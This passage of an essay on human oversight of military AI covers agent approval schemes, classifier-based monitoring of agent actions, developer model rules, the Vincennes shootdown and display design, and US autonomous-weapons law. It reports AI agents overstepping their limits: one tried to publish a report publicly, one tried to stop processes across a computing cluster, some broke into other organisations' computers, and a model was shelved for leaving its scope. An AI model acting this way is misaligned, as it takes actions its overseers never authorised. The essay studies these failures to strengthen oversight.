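Suppose that at 14:06 an officer approves a whole plan: "move the drone closer, confirm the identity, alert Battery B, fire". The last step depends on a confirmation she hasn't seen and on conditions at the bridge, which may have changed by 14:12. She has in effect given the software standing authority. But if she has to approve each of the agent's 60 tool calls separately, she may have stopped reading the requests by the time the one to fire arrives.

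A sensible compromise is for the operator to approve the plan once for all the steps that are easy to undo, and for the system to ask her separately just before each of the others. That might reduce 60 prompts to three. On Anthropic's figures, so few prompts would keep her near the 17 per cent rate rather than the 5 per cent rate, which is an improvement, but she would still let most dangerous commands through.

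Anthropic instead made the classifier the default for new sessions on several plans from August 2026. In this "auto mode", no person approves most calls. The agent acts unless the classifier blocks it, and it goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. For programming, the evidence supports the change reasonably well, though Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

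The same argument doesn't work for a strike. A programmer's approval mainly serves to catch mistakes, so a classifier that catches more of them is a good replacement. A commander's approval also authorises the strike, and no classifier has the authority to do that. A classifier could still block faulty proposals before they reach the commander, leaving her fewer to judge and more time for each.

### What developers ask of their models

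OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules about how far their models should go without asking. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the user and agent should share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. OpenAI recommends storing these terms as data, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Every such agreement must have an end time, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new one. The agent and anything it delegates work to must stay within the same limits, even when exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest.

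These limits resemble those of a military order, but OpenAI's rules let the original user or developer widen the scope. The model cannot verify whether that user holds engagement authority, so other software has to check.

Another OpenAI rule would be dangerous near a weapon. It allows an agent to take steps that are logically necessary for a request without waiting for approval, as long as it tells the user what it will do. This saves time when booking a trip, but if an officer types "stop that vehicle", some kind of attack may be logically necessary, even though she only wanted a plan. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should also fill in details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. At the bridge, filling in the details would turn a recommendation into a proposed action.

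OpenAI wants the model to ask before taking sensitive or irreversible actions and to explain what information it will send, to whom, and whether the recipient looks trustworthy. The company also warns that too many trivial confirmations can teach users to accept everything, which fits Anthropic's findings.

Under OpenAI's rules on uncertainty, the model should state its assumptions, ask when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, and not change a factual answer to suit the user. OpenAI gives these rules less force than its rules on scope and side effects, which no developer or user can override. The rule about stating assumptions is only a guideline, which the context of a request can override. A military developer who asks for one-line answers could therefore remove the caveats from every summary without breaking OpenAI's rules, though the limits on action would still apply.

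Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement in real decisions than on a list of limits. It sets high standards of honesty, including that Claude should express no more and no less confidence than it has. It also says Claude should not take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden, or would forbid if asked. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working without constant questions, but a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

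A rule against actions the commander would forbid if asked covers cases that nobody thought to list. But it requires the model to guess correctly what the commander would say, while ordinary software can enforce a list of permitted tools. For a weapon, the list is the better main safeguard, and good judgement is useful for whatever the list leaves out.

The two companies' approaches may now be closer. According to Releasebot, on 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and revised its guidance on side effects and oversight. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which is not always how they do behave. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow the rules. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, so a special model for a government may have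 different rules.

### Exceeding the task, and what is known of military agents

Several events in 2026 showed models going beyond their tasks. Besides the billing case, Anthropic described one in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training work in progress. The classifier blocked both attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' computers during cyber-security tests. In September, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

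All this evidence comes from civilian settings. It shows that capable agents sometimes exceed their limits, but not how often they would do so on a military network, where access may be tighter and the pressure to finish a task may be greater.

Much less is public about agents in military command software. Drinkall's list of US contracts up to July 2025 includes Thunderforge, a project by Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft to draft operations plans and orders and test options in automated wargames, initially for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon also gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts to develop agents for military work. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon announced an "Agent Network" for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

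These descriptions give the agents' purpose, but not which tool calls the agents may make or who must approve those calls. Thunderforge's plans include human oversight, which could mean that an officer reads every draft order before sending it, or that an officer approves a plan and lets the agent send the orders. A list of each agent's tools, with the approval each one requires, would make this clear.

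## Interface design: showing what an output is and what happens next

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry supports neither of two conflicting accounts of what the ship's Aegis combat system did. Kahn and colleagues hold that it correctly identified an airliner and that the crew overrode it. According to EBSCO, it tentatively identified the aircraft as a possible threat.

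### What Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes Admiral William Crowe's comments on Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report. Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained a human judgement. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing steadily until the missiles hit. It also recorded the aircraft's reply to the ship's friend-or-foe query, a code in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. These data fitted an airliner, but a fighter could have sent the same reply, so the crew had to analyse the information from Aegis to judge what the aircraft was.

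An operator first marked the track "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor then selected it as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force and airlines shared, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His query set picked up replies from a fixed area that did not move with the selected track, so it stayed on the airfield as the airliner flew away. A military aircraft on the ground there probably replied, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried its signal to the ship. The supervisor saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and attributed it to the airliner. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives the same explanation.

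He reported a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and somebody typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen. Within about a minute, the ship's air-warfare officer was telling the admiral in command of the task force about an inbound Iranian F-14. The admiral, who had no usable live data link and could not check the report, agreed that the ship could engage if it warned the aircraft first. One officer in the control room jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the tag on the screen still read "F-14".

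When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began to report that it was descending, but it did not descend before the missiles hit. The large screen showed position, course and speed, but could not show live altitude. Altitude appeared on a small readout at each console, among about ten other items. The air-warfare officer had a readout directly in front of him but relied on the shouted reports. The investigators suggested that the petty officer had misread the readout, or that his listeners had mistaken ranges for altitudes. They also thought that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected.

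The reviewing officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any single report had decided the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 tag, the track would have remained "assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the most harmful label on the screen was the first one, "assumed hostile", which an operator had applied when all anyone knew about the aircraft was where it had taken off.

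The investigators called Aegis's performance excellent and found no negligence by anyone in the Navy. But they also asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screen, and to find a way to make the query set follow the selected track. Crowe added that the captain needed some means of separating crucial information from the rest. Time's *blaming men not machines* therefore oversimplified the findings when it reported, after they leaked, that the blame had fallen on the crew rather than on Aegis.

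### The display the Navy built next

The shootdown led the Navy to start the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. One of its products was a decision-support display for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer who advises him. *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (Rummel, 1995) describes a draft of the display whose seven windows come close to separating the kinds of output.

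| Window | What it showed | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|
| Track profile | Altitude, speed or range over the last 12 minutes | Information |
| Alerts | Events such as "turned inbound" or "within Exocet range" | Information and analysis |
| Comparison to norms | How well the track's data fitted each type of aircraft | Analysis |
| Intent hypotheses | Evidence and assumptions for "attack", "harass" and "air distress" | Analysis |
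| Template | What an attacker would do and when, beside what the track had done | Analysis and prediction |
| Response manager | Planned actions and when each was due | Recommendation |
| Track priority list | Tracks in order of urgency, with the next action for each | Recommendation |

The first window addresses the altitude error on the Vincennes, because a line that has risen for five minutes is much harder to misread than a number that changes every few seconds.

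For each hypothesis, the draft's intent window listed the supporting evidence and the assumptions needed to believe it, but not the evidence against it. For Flight 655, "attack" would have looked well supported: the aircraft was heading for the ship, had not answered warnings and had taken off from a military airfield. Its steady climb would have appeared under a different hypothesis, if at all. The later prototype also listed the evidence against each hypothesis, which is a clear improvement.

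Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested the prototype display with eight teams of experienced officers in simulated crises. The teams used their usual system either alone or with the display. With the display, they identified more of the critical contacts early, needed fewer messages to clarify the situation and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

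The results are good, and the participants were the right kind of people for the test. But the developers ran it themselves, with only eight teams, and they tested the display as a whole, so nobody can tell which windows helped. The last result also concerns the opposite of the error on the Vincennes, where the crew took defensive action against an aircraft that was no threat. To show that the display would help prevent that error, the developers would have to count how often teams fired on harmless aircraft with and without it.

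Rummel had earlier asked 16 officers, with an average of 18 years' service, what they thought of the draft. They liked the altitude history, and most found most of the windows useful, but they also had objections. One commanding officer said he could not read the display when he was short of time and would not need it otherwise. He and others feared losing sight of the whole situation while they studied one track. Several worried about the number of alerts, since existing systems could already produce ten a minute and crews often switched them off. One officer overlooked a white alert because it appeared below red and yellow ones.

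A display can also push people towards a decision. One version of the comparison window used a grid of coloured cells to show which aircraft types fitted the data. An officer who had tried a similar grid in training said that a crew following it blindly could shoot its own side. Another worried that drawing weapon ranges on the track's graph would make the track look hostile.

Rummel also asked 11 of them how they would use the complete screen. Five would have started with the analysis windows, three would have started with the priority list and then checked its suggestions, and three were reluctant to use the screen at all. Putting the analysis and the recommendation in separate windows doesn't make people read the analysis first, so an operator can still start with the recommendation and look for reasons to accept it.

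These were opinions about a draft, and people often misjudge what helps them. They are still a useful list of ways the measures below could fail.

### Labels, and a way back to the sensor

The simplest measure is to label each item on the screen with the kind of output it is, using a word and a visual code. An identification would carry the word "judged". A forecast would carry the word "forecast" and the dashed outline that military maps already use for anticipated positions. The code should not depend on colour alone, because some operators are colour-blind and control rooms are often dark. As with language-model summaries, ordinary software should assign the label, based on which program produced the item.

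I know of no experiment that has tested labels for these seven kinds of output. The case for them rests on incidents such as the Vincennes, where the tag "F-14" would have looked the same if three sensors had agreed on it. The large screen allowed 24 characters for a tag, enough for a slightly abbreviated version of "F-14? One code reading, 06:50".

Labels on a screen don't cover information that people pass on by voice. Both errors on the Vincennes spread that way, and Miller and colleagues had noticed years earlier that information often reached a ship's crew over the voice circuits before it appeared on their consoles. Crews would therefore also need a spoken form of the label, such as "judged hostile, one source", and a habit of repeating it in full.

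Labels can also clutter the map. Fifty tracks with four labels each would add 200 labels. A designer can avoid most of the clutter by leaving plain sensor information unmarked, marking judgements and forecasts, and showing details only for the track the operator has selected.

A label is more useful if the operator can open it and see the sensor record behind it. On the Vincennes, that record would have shown that the military code arrived once, from the airfield. The airliner was 47 nautical miles from the ship when radar first detected it, and about 34 miles away when it was reported as an F-14. A line reading "reply from 47 miles, track at 34 miles" would have shown the mistake to anyone who opened the label.

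The one or two facts that could overturn an identification should be on the screen from the start, with the rest of the record behind a link, because operators may not open the link. For an approaching aircraft, one of those facts is whether it is climbing or descending. For the vehicle at the bridge, the facts to show are the latest picture and its age. The air-warfare officer did not look at a readout directly in front of him, and Rummel's officers strongly disliked having to click for information. In the Berlin experiment on automation bias, the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis were the ones who had skipped some of the readings.

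### Showing doubt and giving reasons

An uncertainty display can be a number, a symbol that fades or a region drawn around a position. The best evidence for using one comes from a follow-up to the icing experiment, in which McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid that was sometimes wrong about the ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half could see its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

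A confidence figure for each case helps the operator decide which cases to check. Suppose software makes 20 errors in 100 identifications, with 95 per cent accuracy in half the cases and 65 per cent in the other half, and she has time to check 50. If she knows only the overall accuracy and checks at random, she will find about 10 errors. If the screen shows her which half is less reliable, she can check that half and find 17 or 18. This works only if the confidence figures are well calibrated, since a system that gives its wrong identifications high confidence would lead her to check the wrong half.

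An operator may want to know more about advice than how uncertain its numbers are. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a fuller scheme called situation awareness-based agent transparency. They used "agent" to mean any software that plans or acts with some independence, and distinguished three levels of information it should show people.

| Level | What the software shows | At the bridge |
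|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, its present state and its plan | "Keep the vehicle off the far bank: artillery at 14:12" |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it has considered | "The drone cannot get closer before 14:15; Battery B is in range" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | "70 per cent chance of stopping it; the east span may fall" |

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the scheme with 30 people who directed several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission the software offered a preferred plan and an alternative. The preferred plan was wrong in three missions out of eight because the software had not taken into account information such as the commander's intent. The more levels people saw, the better they were at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. They took no longer to decide and their workload did not rise, which is evidence against the usual objection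 that giving reasons slows people down, at least for a task of that size.

More detail does not always help, though. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues (2016), people guided a convoy while software suggested route changes, about a third of which were wrong. People who saw the software's reasons showed less automation bias than people who saw none. A third group saw the reasons plus extra, ambiguous detail, and showed about as much automation bias as the group that saw no reasons.

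Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. When Bansal and colleagues (2021) added explanations to an AI's answers to questions about reviews and logic problems, people were more likely to accept the answers, whether right or wrong.

These results probably differ because of what people could do with the reasons. In Mercado's experiment, participants had other information to compare the plan with, so a stated reason gave them something to check. Bansal's explanations mostly pointed to whatever supported the AI's answer. A display that follows Mercado's example would show the evidence against an identification and list what the software did not consider. A commander would learn more from the note "Ignores damage to the bridge" than from a paragraph about why artillery is a good idea.

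The transparency scheme has the same gap as the four-stage model of automation. An operator could see all three levels and still not know whether anyone has ordered the strike, or whether it will go ahead if she does nothing.

### Asking for a judgement before showing one

The interface can also prevent an operator from simply adopting the software's answer by withholding it until she has given her own. She looks at the picture, enters "hostile", "not hostile" or "can't tell", and only then sees the software's identification. If the two differ, the screen flags the difference and she looks again.

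This also makes her agreement worth more, because she cannot have copied it from the software.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three designs of this general kind with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One design made people answer before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply adding explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a programme office that chooses its interface by user preference will tend to reject the most effective designs.

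Recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's can also make people stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record an answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The step therefore makes sense where wrong advice is dangerous and the operator has her own evidence. If she has only a symbol on a map, her first answer would be a guess, and defending it would do harm.

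Asking for first answers also takes time, about 11 hours a day for 5,000 candidate targets at eight seconds each. A headquarters could ask for them only when an item is about to become a proposed strike, and for a random sample of the rest. A gunner who has only eight seconds in total can't use this step.

### Acknowledging, agreeing and authorising

The captain of the Vincennes raised his hand to acknowledge the words "possible COMAIR", but he neither accepted nor rejected them, and nobody followed up. A button marked "accept" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean that the operator has seen the item, agrees with it, or orders what it proposes.

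The interface should have three separate controls. "Seen" records only that the message arrived. "Agree" records the operator's judgement of one particular claim, such as the identity, and of nothing else. "Authorise" sends an order, works only for an account that holds engagement authority, and requires a target, limits and an end time. Only "Authorise" should be connected to the battery.

The TADMUS draft shows how easily a designer can make a recorded click look like a completed action. Its response window put a button marked "Do it" beside each action as it fell due. When the officer clicked, the label changed to "Done". The button only prompted him and recorded his answer, while the crew carried out the action on other consoles. An officer in a hurry could have clicked "Do it", read "Done", and believed that a warning had gone out when it had not. Many of the officers wanted the other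 consoles to report completed actions automatically. One calculated that three tracks with six actions each in three minutes would require a click every ten seconds.

The draft could also tick off the rules of engagement as the track met them, but several officers feared that a column of ticks would look like permission and lead to premature firing. One said that a ship may hold its fire even when every condition is met. Four-fifths of the officers preferred to keep the rules in a separate box from the planned actions. A screen designed this way would show "conditions met: 4 of 4" and "ordered: no" in different places.

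The evidence on whether separate controls prevent accidents is mixed. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state during a drill. According to the US Federal Communications Commission's investigators, the software displayed the same question before a real alert as before a test. This was bad design, but the employee told them he believed the attack was real, in which case a clearer button would not have stopped him. A second person might have, and the agency afterwards required two. On the Vincennes, the captain had to turn a key to fire, which protected against an accidental launch but not against a mistaken belief.

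People can also learn to click three buttons in a row as thoughtlessly as one. When Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings, the visual response dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, but less if the warning's appearance changed. A military display can't keep changing its symbols, because operators need them to mean the same thing every day, but it can vary what the operator has to do. If the commander has to mark the target vehicle on the newest picture before "authorise" will work, she has to find it first, and the answer differs each time. This step should be required only for orders that can't be reversed, since frequent prompts wore down the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment.

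### Mode, default and time left

An operator also has to know what the software will do next if she does nothing. One line, always in the same place, can give the mode, the default and any deadline: "Battery B fires only if you authorise", or "Battery B fires at 14:12 unless you stop it".

One reason to want such a line is the trouble the Patriot crews had with "ready", which meant one thing in semi-automatic mode and another in automatic. Another is a civil aviation accident in January 1992, when an Air Inter Airbus hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The investigators thought it most likely that the crew had wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode in which nearly the same digits meant a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, several times as steep.

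However, a mode line alone is weak protection. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, with the mode display in its usual place. The pilots often failed to check the display after choosing a mode themselves, and often missed mode changes that the automation made.

The effect should therefore also appear on the control the operator is about to use. If staff at the Patriot headquarters had seen "Ready: launches at the selected track immediately" instead of "Ready", the tactical director would not have needed to remember the mode. The software can change the wording when the mode changes.

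Displays should also distinguish between two kinds of countdown. When time runs out, a proposal lapses harmlessly under management by consent, but the weapon fires under management by exception. If both appear as the same red clock, an operator may rush to approve a proposal that she could safely have left to expire. The first kind could be a plain line of text, "offer ends 14:12", and only the second should count down and sound an alarm. Rummel's officers also objected to clocks because tactics at sea depend on range rather than time. A ship's display should therefore show the distance at which the operator can no longer choose, as well as the minutes left.

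Human teams also have defaults for what happens when no one objects. The captain of the Vincennes worked by what the Navy calls command by negation, under which subordinates' decisions stand unless a superior intervenes. He was busy with a gun battle against small boats and said nothing about the air picture, so the crew's identification of an F-14 stood. A mode line on his screen could have read "F-14 identification stands unless you object", though he might not have looked at it during the battle.

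### Approvals that expire

An approval should lapse when the facts it was based on change, so the battery's software compares the stored order with the latest data just before firing. If the order has expired, the camera has lost the vehicle, or somebody has changed the vehicle's recorded identity, the software reports that it has no valid order.

The admiral agreed to an engagement when the USS Vincennes reported a closing F-14 at 28 miles. The ship's captain fired about three minutes later, at roughly 10 miles. In between, an officer in his control room said the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain of another ship, USS Sides, judged it to be no threat. If the agreement had been tied to the identification "F-14", it would have lapsed as soon as somebody entered either doubt into the system. Nobody entered them, so the measure depends on giving people a quick way to record a doubt.

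Approvals that expire when conditions change can also lapse needlessly. Suppose the software checks the conditions once a minute, and each check has a 5 per cent chance of cancelling a good order because of a passing fault. Over ten minutes, the order has about a 40 per cent chance of being cancelled. A commander who has to renew four orders in ten will soon renew them by reflex. The engineers would have to bring the false-alarm rate well below 1 per cent, or require a second check before the software cancels anything. No published trial seems to have measured whether expiring approvals prevent mistakes in practice. The main reason to use them is that an order would otherwise stay valid after the reasons for it had gone.

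### A record of what was on the screen

Fogarty's team could reconstruct the airliner's flight second by second because the ship had recorded its radar and command data on tape. Without the tapes, they would have had to rely on witnesses, several of whom remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, when it was actually near 13,000 feet and climbing. The investigators concluded that one of these men had remembered the altitude of the wreck as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

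The US Department of Defense records that nobody could recover the console actions of the captain, the air-warfare officer or the tactical action officer from the tapes. The investigators therefore knew what data the ship held, but not what the three most important people had called up on their displays.

A useful log therefore stores what the operator's own screen showed at each decision: the picture and its age, the labels and the mode line. It also stores which details she opened and which control she pressed.

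A log can't show what she noticed, and if she knows that it counts the pictures she opens, she may open them without looking. Commanders could reduce this risk by using the logs mainly to find faults in the display, and by never setting a target for the number of pictures opened.

### A screen for the vehicle at the bridge

The measures might work together as follows for a commander at 14:08, with the software set to management by consent. She has already answered the first question, so she can see the software's identification.

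| Part of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Strip along the top, always visible | "CONSENT. Nothing ordered. If you do nothing, no strike; offer ends 14:12" |
| Picture | The last frame from drone 3, with "14:06, two minutes old" in large type |
| Her own judgement | "You: can't tell" |
| Software's judgement | "Judged: armoured vehicle, 80%. For: outline, length. Against: no weapon visible. Not checked: markings, friendly patrols" |
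| Map | Solid symbol at the east end; dashed symbol on the far bank marked "forecast 14:25" |
| Advice, closed until she opens it | "To keep it off the far bank: 1. artillery, 2. closer look. Ignores damage to the bridge" |
| Proposal | "Battery B, two rounds, this grid reference, 14:12" |
| Controls on the left | "Seen", "Agree with identity", "Send back with a question" |
| Control on the right, under a cover | "Authorise: Battery B will fire at 14:12" |

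At 14:09 the vehicle moves forty metres. The proposal turns grey, the words "position changed" appear across it, and "authorise" stops working until the staff send a new proposal. Meanwhile, the commander sends the identification back with a question about the markings. A patrol reports an enemy tank. At 14:11 she receives the new proposal for 14:15, marks the tank on a fresh picture, sets her limits and authorises the strike.

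The most important change on the screen comes when she gives the order. The battery, which until then would not fire without her order, will now fire unless somebody stops it. The strip has to show this: "ORDERED by you, 14:11. Battery B fires at 14:15 unless somebody stops it. Order ends 14:20." A stop control with no cover and no confirmation step replaces the control she has just used. If a bus drives onto the bridge at 14:13, she should be able to stop the guns with one movement.

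An analyst looking at the same vehicle would have no "authorise" control. The officer at the guns would have a much smaller screen, with only the order, its limits, the newest picture and the stop control. He does not need the forecast or the ranking of options, and reading them would take time he needs to check the bridge.

This screen is an untested illustration, and it may well show too much for a commander with several targets to consider. If items have to be removed, the strip, the picture with its age and the stop control should be the last to go, because each of them can change her answer within seconds.

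### A test of whether operators understand it

Developers usually test a display by asking whether people like it and whether they decide faster. Neither shows that operators understand what they are looking at. A comprehension test would check this directly, using a method that the engineer Mica Endsley developed for pilots in the 1980s. The experimenter stops a realistic exercise without warning, blanks the screen and asks a few questions. For an AI output, these might be:

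1. What did a sensor register, and what did software or a person conclude from it?
2. What is the identification based on, and how old is the newest evidence?
3. What has nobody checked?
4. Has anybody ordered anything? Who, and until when?
5. What will happen in the next five minutes if you do nothing?
6. What would the control nearest your hand do if you pressed it now?

The exercise log supplies the correct answers. The scenarios should include situations that have misled people before: a forecast that looks like a sighting, two reports that come from one sensor, a ten-minute-old picture, and a change of mode halfway through. Half the operators should use the existing display so that the developers can tell whether the new one is better.

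Question 5 needs careful scoring, because it often has only two answers. If operators who don't know guess, half of them will be right. A score of 80 per cent then means only 60 per cent knew. The experimenters can make correct guesses less likely by asking for the time and the weapon as well.

Testing against a high standard also takes many trials. If operators answer question 5 correctly 300 times in a row, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. Twenty correct answers in a row would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 14 per cent. Thirty operators who each face ten stops would provide 300 answers, but answers from the same person are not fully independent, so adding operators would be better than adding stops.

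Operators who expect the test to ask about the mode will check it more often than they would in war. Some stops should therefore come late in a long shift, after hundreds of routine items, and the testers should repeat the exercise some months after training. Operators who can answer the questions may still make bad decisions. The air-warfare officer on the Vincennes surely knew where to find the altitude but did not look. The exercise should therefore also include proposals with planted faults, to show whether operators reject the bad strikes.

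If many operators get the same question wrong, the developers should change the screen before they blame the training. If more than a very few operators can't say what happens when they do nothing, the force should not connect that display to a weapon that fires unless the operator stops it.

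## Law and policy: which outputs the rules cover

The main rules on military AI do not appear to require a screen to show whether an item is an observation, a judgement, a forecast or advice. The most detailed rules govern weapons that select and attack targets. Software that only recommends a strike is subject mainly to the general law of targeting. One American rule required a warning on some AI-generated analysis, but the White House probably cancelled it in June 2026.

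### Authorised action: Directive 3000.09

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, from 2012. It covers weapon systems and sorts them by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks its own targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may find targets and point them out, but it attacks only those an operator has selected.

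| At the bridge | Status under the directive |
|---|---|
| A drone searches the area and attacks any vehicle it classes as armoured | Autonomous weapon |
| The same drone, but an officer watches and can stop each attack | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon |
| The drone reports a vehicle, an officer selects it, and the drone homes in on it | Semi-autonomous weapon |
| Software recommends a strike, and a gun crew fires ordinary shells | Outside the directive |

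The same program could produce "armoured vehicle, 80 per cent" in all four rows. Management by exception belongs in the second row and management by consent in the third, so whether a weapon acts when the operator does nothing affects its legal category as well as the operator's job.

Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement beforehand by giving standing authority, so the rule doesn't require someone to approve every attack. Many people think it does. A colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said so publicly in 2021, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". The people who apply the rule still have wide discretion over what counts as "appropriate".

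The directive also requires that trained operators can readily understand the interface, that it gives them feedback on the system's status, and that there be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This supports the mode line from the previous section more than it supports labels on identifications and forecasts. A display can correctly report that the weapon is armed and tracking without showing that "hostile" is based on a single radio reply. The directive sets no maximum error rate for "readily understandable", so a programme office can decide how much confusion is acceptable.

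### The version in force

The latest published version of the directive dates from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July, and no replacement seems to have become public since. The 2023 version is probably still in force in late 2026.

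That conclusion is uncertain because the Pentagon doesn't always announce such changes. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of the joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not release. The revised text describes current systems, in which "a human initiates actions", and future ones, in which AI initiates them and people monitor, which would be a move from consent towards exception. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing the present and the doctrine's new chapter is about the future.

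Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, worried that the Pentagon was revising its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons too fast. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he feared more friendly fire and civilian harm if the update weakened the existing reviews. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that begin with a targeting recommendation, a kind the 2023 directive barely covers.

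### Recommendations: the gap and the reply

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive leaves a serious gap by not covering software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. They say policymakers have paid less attention to such software because a person still makes the decision. But the software has already determined which options the operator sees, and under time pressure the operator can't easily check them. Corrupted data, an old map or a model whose output is skewed towards what its user wants to hear can then lead to a strike even though a human was formally in control.

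Their list of technical failures comes from experiments with AI models, so it shows what could go wrong but not how often. The reliance experiments and the accounts of Maven give the institutional part of the argument better support.

Defenders of the present rules can reply that a recommendation has no legal force. The commander has the same duties whether the advice comes from software or from a major on her staff. The law of armed conflict, targeting doctrine and her rules of engagement all bind her, and she can't excuse an unlawful attack by saying she followed a ranked list. A weapons directive extended to every program that informs her could also cover maps and weather forecasts.

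This reply is right about who is responsible for the strike, but it doesn't cover how developers built and tested the software. The law of targeting doesn't require a developer to show the age of a picture, keep a log or measure how often a recommendation is wrong. At Minab all the ordinary duties applied, and an outdated classification still reached the target list. The doctrine is also partly unfinished. According to NDTV, the revised text calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them.

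Other policies fill some of the gap. Software that supplies safety-related information falls within the safety standard's control categories, and a law for the 2026 budget year requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess AI models. A 2021 Pentagon memo sets out six tenets of responsible AI, which apply to decision support as well as weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, asked officials on ten AI projects about the tenets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anybody would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

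Ten projects out of more than 300 can't establish a rate for the whole department, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The staffing figures are harder to dismiss. The office that helps teach the tenets had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of those posts by February 2026. The review's director also pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, which has less force than a department instruction.

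Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the updated directive to make one person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and to require a legal review of the software. They also want operators to review every such target carefully at each stage of targeting. Whether that is practical depends on what counts as a target. For the 342 strikes a day that the United States averaged in the Iran war, three ten-minute reviews per strike would take 171 hours, or about 17 people on ten-hour shifts. A command could staff that. Reviewing every detection this way would take many times as many people, and the reviewers would probably start skimming.

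They also ask for records of a model's written reasoning. These records would help investigators, but the reasoning a model writes may not be what produced its answer, so a record of the sources it used would be more reliable.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a different change. It would apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to any agent that meets it, including software that commands munitions, so a developer could not escape the directive by moving the decision from the drone to a server. The change would not clearly cover a program that recommends a strike and waits for approval, which is the case that concerns Rosen and Anderson-Samways. CSIS also says the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but that is broader than CSIS's own definition. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two readings, and the directive might cover Maven under only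 one of them.

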